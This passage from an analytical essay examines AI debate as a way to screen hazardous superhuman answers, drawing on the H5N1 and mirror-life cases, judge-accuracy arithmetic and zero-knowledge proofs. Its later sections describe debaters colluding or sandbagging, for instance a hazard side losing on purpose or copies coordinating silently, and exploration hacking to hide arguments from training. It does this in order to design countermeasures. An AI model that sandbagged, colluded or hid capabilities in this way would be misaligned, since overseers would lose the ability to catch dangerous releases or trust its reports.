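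The idea has returned on a small scale. Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* describes an undergraduate course that Ellad Tadmor, an engineering professor, began teaching at the University of Minnesota in 2018. Students argue opposite sides of an issue before a jury of local volunteers. Topics have included federal investment in nuclear power and mandatory civil service, so the juries decide questions that mix facts and values, which Kantrowitz wanted to keep out of court.

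### Two reviews of the same flu research

In 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two papers and considered whether they should be published, a question much closer to the one about superhuman answers. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each led a study of a modified form of H5N1, a bird flu virus, that could spread through the air between ferrets.

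In December, the board recommended withholding key details. Its members feared that someone could use them to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that the board proposed giving the full information only to selected scientists. The advice was not binding, but *Science* and *Nature* both held the papers back.

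Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

Several things had changed between the two recommendations. The NIH, the US agency that funded both studies, listed new and clarified information in the manuscripts, advice from influenza specialists, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and security information. The board now judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, the first reason given in dvm360's *Avian flu studies are fit to print, says US biosecurity board*. It also saw a more direct benefit for monitoring dangerous flu strains. The government had also launched a new policy the day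 before the announcement, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

The board lowered its estimate of the uplift and raised its estimate of the benefit. Because the manuscripts, the evidence and the policy all changed within a few months, one cannot tell from the votes which change mattered most. Outsiders also could not check the unpublished data. The board still worried somewhat about misuse, but it no longer thought this justified withholding the papers.

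The first recommendation gave the authors a reason to explain their results more clearly, and a good AI debate could do the same when a manuscript is unclear. But authors who want to publish also have a reason to keep revising until the text sounds harmless. Reviewers could guard against this by having the two sides debate the differences between versions. They should give weight to new evidence that an answer gives little uplift, but not to gentler wording.

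A single verdict can hide how divided a panel was. All 18 board members reviewed the same paper, and they voted 12 to 6 to recommend publication. When a panel is this divided, the voting rule may matter as much as the arguments. A three-quarters majority would have required 14 votes, so under that rule the board could not have recommended publication.

Both journals published the papers later in 2012, and nobody is publicly known to have used either one to cause harm. This supports the majority only weakly, because even if publication had created a 1% chance of an attack each year, there would still have been an 87% chance of 14 years without one.

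### Forecasters who kept their opinions

New evidence changed the advice of most members of the flu board. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for evidence that could also change the views of people who disagree about the danger of AI. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. According to the institute's full report, the project ran in April and May 2023, after a 2022 forecasting tournament revealed large differences between specialists and generalist forecasters.

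The 22 participants formed two groups. The concerned group consisted of specialists, and the sceptical group consisted mainly of superforecasters. These were their median forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*:

| Group | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
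| Concerned | 20% | 40% |
| Sceptical | 0.12% | 30% |

Neither group had moved much towards the other by the end. The figures in the last column cover a wider range of outcomes, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this longer-term result, which suggests that many sceptics thought AI could eventually do great harm but doubted it would do so this century.

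The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change people's forecasts. One of the best was whether an organisation that tests AI models would find one that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the Institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or about one percentage point out of 20.

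Arithmetic helps explain why the cruxes had so little effect. A 20% forecast means odds of 1 to 4, while 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe were coming as if it were not. A consistent sceptic must also think such evidence is unlikely to turn up. Someone whose forecast is 0.12% can see at most a 1% chance of later learning something that raises it to 12%, because 1% of 12% is already 0.12%.

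Two months of discussion left well-informed people far apart, which is discouraging for reviewers. Better access to the other side's arguments apparently was not enough. But the Institute had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, and many had thought about the subject for a long time, so an ordinary judge might be easier to persuade. The participants were also trying to understand one another rather than persuade a judge. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, is presented as an exploration of the method's limits. Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100, so the project measured agreement rather than accuracy.

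### Scientists who warned against their own project

Some of the researchers who had hoped to create mirror life changed their minds much more. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned against making mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, arguing that the bacteria could resist many of the immune defences that protect people and other living things. The mirror-life question in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment is based on this warning.

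Several of the authors had a stake in mirror-life research. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they included recipients of a $3 million grant, awarded in 2019, to design and build synthetic mirror cells. One of them, the biochemist Kate Adamala, had come to fear that mirror bacteria could cause irreversible ecological damage and loss of life, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

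A warning is stronger evidence of danger when it goes against the speaker's interests. Suppose a scientist who wants to build something would warn against it 30% of the time if it were dangerous and 1% of the time if it were safe. Hearing that warning should multiply the odds of danger by 30. If a campaigner would give a warning 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe, the warning should multiply the odds by only 1.5. In an AI debate, the hazard side has to argue that an answer is dangerous whether or not it is, so its warning alone is not evidence of danger. Reviewers might learn more if the safe side conceded an important point, provided its training didn't reward it for doing so.

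Experts could examine the scientists' claim one piece at a time. Adamala said that building a mirror cell did not depend on breakthroughs that might never happen, and that she could list the remaining steps. The 38 authors included specialists in immunology, plant disease, evolution and ecology as well as people who build artificial cells. Someone who can build a cell may not know how an immune system would react to it, so some authors probably learned new facts. Participants in the AI project, by contrast, had mostly argued over how to interpret facts they already shared.

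The two groups also faced different questions. The forecasters had to give a probability, while the mirror-life researchers had to decide whether to continue a project. Adamala and Glass framed the question as that kind of decision in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, where they argued that mirror bacteria were not worth the risk. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% might both decide to stop, so reviewers may find it easier to agree on whether to release an answer than on how dangerous it is.

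But the authors agreed partly because of how the group formed. The Forecasting Research Institute chose people who disagreed, whereas scientists who rejected the warning about mirror life had no reason to sign it. The process had no judge, and nobody had the job of arguing that the bacteria would be harmless. The authors also put the burden of proof on that side, since they opposed creating mirror organisms "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance". Giving up the work also meant losing relatively little, because nobody was close to finishing it. A company with a finished manuscript would have more to lose by withholding it.

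Two of the warning's authors later wrote in Think Global Health that the group expected mirror bacteria to become possible within 10 to 30 years, or between 2034 and 2054 counting from 2024. In 2026 the earliest date is still eight years away, so events have neither confirmed nor refuted the warning. They may never do so, because if scientists refrain from building mirror bacteria, no one will observe whether they cause an outbreak or turn out to be harmless. Researchers can still test some of the sub-claims without making an organism, for instance by studying how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules.

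## What a debate verdict could support in a release decision

Reviewers with a finished manuscript have more to lose by stopping than the mirror-life scientists did. They therefore need to know how likely an answer is to be dangerous when the debater arguing that it is safe has won.

### From accuracy to a decision

All numbers in this example are invented except the judge's accuracy. Reviewers receive 10,000 superhuman answers, 10 of them dangerous, and hold a debate about each. The judge is equally accurate on dangerous and safe answers. The table compares results for two accuracy rates. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that people reached 88% on questions about stories, while Carro and colleagues found 57.6% in their main group on science and technology.

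| | Judge right 88% of the time | Judge right 57.6% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers cleared | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Safe answers stopped | 1,199 | 4,236 |
| Chance that a cleared answer is dangerous | 0.014% | 0.074% |
| Chance that a stopped answer is dangerous | 0.73% | 0.14% |

Releasing a cleared answer makes sense if the chance that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm, is smaller than the benefit. Suppose the harm would be 10,000 times the benefit. With the better judge, the expected harm is 0.014% × 10,000, or 1.4 times the benefit, so reviewers should withhold the answer even though the safe side won. They would also withhold every answer the judge stopped, so none of the 10,000 debates would change their decision.

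With the 88% judge, the verdict can change the release decision only if the harm is between about 136 and 7,300 times the benefit. Below that range, even answers the judge would stop are worth releasing, and above it, even answers it would clear are not. For the 57.6% judge, the range is only about 735 to 1,360 times. To justify releasing a cleared answer, a judge would have to be right about 91% of the time if the harm is 10,000 times the benefit, and 99.9% of the time if it is a million times the benefit. Acting only on confident verdicts raised people's accuracy on science to about 75%, which is still too low for either case.

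Reviewers could instead accept more false alarms. A cautious judge who caught 99% of dangerous answers and stopped half of the safe ones would clear 0.1 dangerous answers and 4,995 safe ones. A cleared answer would then have a 0.002% chance of being dangerous, which is low enough for release in the example. But reviewers would need evidence that the judge misses only 1% of dangerous answers, and getting it would take roughly 300 superhuman answers known to be dangerous, which nobody has. A judge with a 1% miss rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time, so reviewers could be confident that the true rate was lower only if the judge missed none.

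The result depends just as much on how rare dangerous answers are. If only one of the 10,000 answers were dangerous, the chance that a cleared answer is dangerous would fall to 0.0014%, and the 88% judge would be good enough. The debate does not measure this rate, and reviewers can only guess it.

### When hazards are rare

The experiments measured accuracy at even odds, and that accuracy may not hold when hazards are rare. If a judge knows that only one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and wants to be right as often as possible, the judge should call every answer safe. That judge would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every dangerous answer.

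It would therefore be better to ask the judge only which side had the stronger evidence, and let the reviewers account for how rare hazards are and how much harm they do.

A judge may also stop listening carefully to the hazard side after hearing several hundred debates in which it was wrong. Experimenters could test this by making one side right in only 1 debate out of 50.

### Why extra judges add less than they seem to

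If three judges are each right 88% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict would be wrong only 4% of the time. That error rate would justify releasing cleared answers in the example. The benefit is smaller if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-written labels for online shopping, estimates how many independent votes a panel of *n* judges is worth with the formula

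*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always fail together. Its 21 AI judges had a correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding judges indefinitely at the same correlation would never bring the total above 1 / 0.36, or 2.8.

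Other panels of AI judges had the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had more correlated errors than judges built on different models typically did.

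If nine independent judges were each right 88% of the time, their majority would be wrong in only 0.2% of cases. Reviewers could then release cleared answers even if the harm were about 480,000 times the benefit. If all nine judges failed together on 5.1% of dangerous answers, that limit would drop below 19,000 times the benefit. The 5.1% comes from a different task, and people may share fewer errors than AI models do. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, voting among three people helped about as much as it would if their errors were independent, but the questions were not about catastrophes.

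### A safety case built on debate

Engineers often justify operating a dangerous system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined such an argument for an AI that does research inside an AI company. They wanted to rule out sabotage, such as faked results. The AI would work in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and send out something like a research paper, after which the developers would reset the data centre. The argument rests on four claims:

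1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An AI that plays this well is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the AI is in use, because developers keep debating its work and training it on the results.
4. The AI cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The claim about training fails if the AI engages in exploration hacking, which means avoiding some strong arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. An AI might do this to hide some counterarguments from people. Buhl and colleagues had ideas for detecting exploration hacking but no reliable method. The claim about errors needs judges who do not make systematic mistakes and a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure, and they concluded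 that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

Claims 3 and 4 also require a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. This means *ρk* must be small compared with everything at stake, where *ρ* is the most damage one decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions that pass before developers retrain the AI.

For example, suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, so about ten errors are expected. Sabotage that takes 20 errors would have about a 0.3% chance of succeeding. If a single error is enough, the chance is above 99.9%.

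A single error is enough to publish a dangerous manuscript, and retraining the AI afterwards cannot make readers forget it. The largest possible harm from a decision, *ρ*, is the catastrophe. Release decisions are therefore not low-stakes, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that claims 3 and 4 both fail outside low-stakes settings.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers might extend the argument by using debate to screen many candidate actions before the AI takes any of them. Reviewers could screen several versions of a manuscript this way, but this would not help if every version contained the same dangerous theorem. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that people make fewer errors where errors would be most serious. This may be true of familiar dangers but not of new ones.

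As a more practical precaution, developers in the sketch would hold several debates about the AI's paper before using it, and reject it unless it passed all of them. If the judge were right 88% of the time and its errors were unrelated across debates, a dangerous answer would pass five debates about once in 40,000 attempts, and a safe answer would pass 53% of the time. But five debates between the same AI systems about the same paper would probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

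Even a successful safety case of this kind would show only that the AI is honest. Its answer could still be harmful, because an honest AI might not know how somebody could use its theorem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that informed oversight, in which the overseer learns everything the AI knew when it produced an answer, would not catch harmful side effects that the AI did not foresee.

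### Where the verdict would fit

Reviewers could lower the stakes by releasing an answer in stages, first to a few specialists and then more widely. They could stop the release if someone found a danger, although they could not take the answer back from those who already had it. Staged release would also fit normal safety engineering better than a single verdict. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment because they tend to justify a finished system, while established industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

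A debate could help the kind of committee that *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes for deciding whether to restrict a piece of research. The committee would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. Its members would sign a form covering who could misuse the work and how, how likely and severe the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would help, how much to disclose, and when to reconsider.

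A debate could provide evidence about the likely misuse and the severity of the harm. The committee would still choose the level of disclosure. The date for reconsidering the decision also matters, since a cipher attack becomes less dangerous once banks have replaced the cipher.

### What the debate gives away

The debate may create dangerous information. Suppose a manuscript describes an attack on a cipher, but the attack needs more computer memory than anybody has. The safe side points this out. To win, the hazard side has to explain how an attacker could manage with less memory, and if it succeeds, the transcript contains a better attack than the manuscript.

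A debate can create a new hazard even if the manuscript was harmless. In the example with 10,000 answers, an AI would search 9,990 safe answers for a route to mass harm. If one in 1,000 of those searches produced something usable, the debates would create about ten new hazards, as many as the dangerous answers the reviewers set out to find.

Letting only security-cleared people judge reduces the number of readers. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking the transcript, the chance of a leak is about 3% with three readers and about 18% with 20. But a small panel of cleared officials is likely to share training and outlook, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes.

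Sealing the debate transcript keeps outsiders from reading it but also hides bad decisions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that exceptions for dangerous information could become a cover for selective secrecy, and calls for recorded minutes in the most serious cases. A second cleared panel could audit a sample of sealed verdicts, but more people would then read the transcripts. Reviewers could instead run an AI judge on an offline computer and erase everything except the verdict, so that no human reads the transcript. However, nobody could then audit the reasoning, and the verdict would depend on a weaker AI model.

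The debaters could also argue in abstract terms. The hazard side might claim that "stage B costs less than stage A" without saying what either stage does. This works for a claim about costs that both sides accept as worded, but it works badly when the judge needs to inspect the disputed step. Abstract terms also make it easier to use one word in two senses, as the dishonest debaters did when counting primes. Reviewers could show each judge a different fragment so that nobody sees the whole route, but then no judge could notice that two fragments contradict each other.

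### Proving a danger without describing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a physical version that researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory developed for nuclear disarmament. Inspectors want to check that two warheads match, but the country that owns them will not reveal their design. The country supplies two films in sealed boxes, each already exposed with the inverse image of a warhead. Radiation then passes through each warhead onto a film. If the warhead matches, the two images cancel and leave a flat grey film that reveals nothing about the design. Assigning the films at random makes cheating risky. If a fake had an even chance of passing each test, it would pass ten independent tests about once in 1,000 attempts.

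*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking warheads with digital proofs, which its developers ran in a simulation. Systems like this check something precise, such as whether two objects match or whether records comply with a treaty. Reviewers deciding whether to release an AI's answer have no standard dangerous answer to compare it with.

Proofs about software come closer to a hazard claim. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presented zero-knowledge proofs that older versions of widely used programs contained known security flaws, including Heartbleed in OpenSSL. The proofs did not reveal how to exploit the flaws.

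In March 2026, Google used the method for a new and possibly dangerous result. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced that a future quantum computer could take only a few minutes to break the cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies. It would need about a twentieth of the physical qubits (the basic units of such a computer) that earlier estimates suggested. Google withheld the circuits, which are the sequences of operations for the attack, and published a zero-knowledge proof instead.

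A program took a secret circuit for the most important part of the attack, tested it on 9,024 random inputs, and counted the resources it used. A proof let anyone verify that the program had run and what it had output. A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would have had only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing. The proof therefore settled the kind of sub-claim that the invented cipher debate depended on, how many resources an attack needs, without revealing the attack.

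About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that bugs in Google's program let a circuit hide its most resource-intensive operations. The forged proof passed verification and reported none of these operations, compared with at least 2.1 million in Google's proofs. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. But the episode showed that reviewers who rely on such a proof have to trust its software instead of scientific experts.

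Google's secret lasted about two months. Gidney (2026) reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the French researcher André Schrottenloher matched Google's circuits by combining ideas from its earlier papers. Gidney, who had found the original improvement, thinks the secret would not have lasted long even without those papers. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. Gidney now favours open publication.

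His experience is one case in a small field, and a superhuman answer might be harder to rediscover. Two months could be enough to fix a program, but not to replace the cryptography that banks and governments use. Google's own target for that change was 2029.

A zero-knowledge proof also covers only what a computer can check. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers AI conclusions that depend on a physician's judgment of medical records or a laboratory test of a molecule. It cites earlier work showing limits on short proofs for calculations that rely on outside answers like these, even when nothing needs to be secret. A zero-knowledge proof could not establish that a group wants to attack or that banks will react too slowly. In the cipher case, the hazard side could prove the cost of the attack without revealing the attack, then openly debate the claims about the group and the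 banks.

### When both debaters want the same verdict

The two debaters might not oppose each other. If both AI systems want a manuscript released, the hazard side can lose on purpose by raising weak objections. Suppose it argues properly about the 9,990 safe answers in the example but deliberately loses the debates about the ten dangerous ones. The judge's overall accuracy would fall only from 88% to 87.9%, so the reviewers would probably notice nothing. Yet all ten dangerous answers would pass, and a cleared answer would have a 0.11% chance of being dangerous, slightly higher than the 0.1% chance before the debate.

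Debate training discourages the debaters from collaborating because it rewards each side for winning, and one side's win is the other's loss. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that without such rewards, the debaters gain a reason to collaborate. The rewards may not be enough if the AI systems care about something besides winning, and the systems may receive no rewards at all during a release decision.

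Using two copies of one model keeps the debaters equally skilled but makes collusion easier. Buhl and colleagues note that copies might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict what the other will do. A copy that would understate a manuscript's dangers can expect its opponent to do the same.

Instructions can only partly prevent a debater from giving up. Carro and colleagues forbade their debaters to concede, but a debater could still argue weakly. The rule also prevented honest agreement, which Irving and colleagues had allowed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* recommends giving both sides identical prompts, partly because a model told that its answer is wrong may give up. If it did so every time, the judge would score 100% in experiments, but the method would be useless on a question whose answer nobody knew.

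Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that designers can readily prevent collusion among AI systems that answer questions, even superintelligent ones. He listed conditions that help or hinder it, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his later restatement, added limits on communication. A debate between two copies meets few of the conditions that hinder collusion:

| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Two copies in a debate |
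|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Two |
| Similarity | Shared history and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Almost identical |
| Communication | Free | Restricted | Each reads the other's speeches |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Single and mostly hidden | Depends on the design |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion survives | Collusion fails | Collusion probably fails |

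A common objection is that systems much more intelligent than people would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it, despite any obstacles people had set up. Drexler replied that such systems would also realise that different systems were checking their work, and so would see deception as risky. He agreed with Christiano that the case for inevitable collusion rests on unstated assumptions. But Drexler's reply depends on having many different systems, so it gives little reassurance about two copies of one model.

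Following Drexler's advice, reviewers could use a model from a different company for the hazard side, erase its memory between debates, and add several independent critics, any one of which could stop the release. But models from different companies may not be equally skilled, and more critics would cause more false alarms and give more systems access to the secret.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a debate in which each side can inspect the other's internal workings and show the judge evidence of bad intentions. This could expose a plan to collude, but a debater that is a copy of its opponent and shares the plan would have no reason to reveal it, so a different system should do the inspecting.

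Reviewers could also test whether the hazard side is arguing as well as it can. Buhl and colleagues suggest training one debater further while keeping its opponent fixed, to see whether the opponent's results get much worse. If extra training suddenly made the hazard side win far more often, it might have been holding back strong arguments. A simpler test would mix in 20 answers already known to be dangerous, such as attacks on ciphers nobody uses any more. If the judge is right 88% of the time, a hazard side that argued its best should win about 18 of these debates, while one that lost on purpose would win almost none. However, an AI that recognised the old ciphers could argue its best about those and still deliberately lose the debates about new ones.
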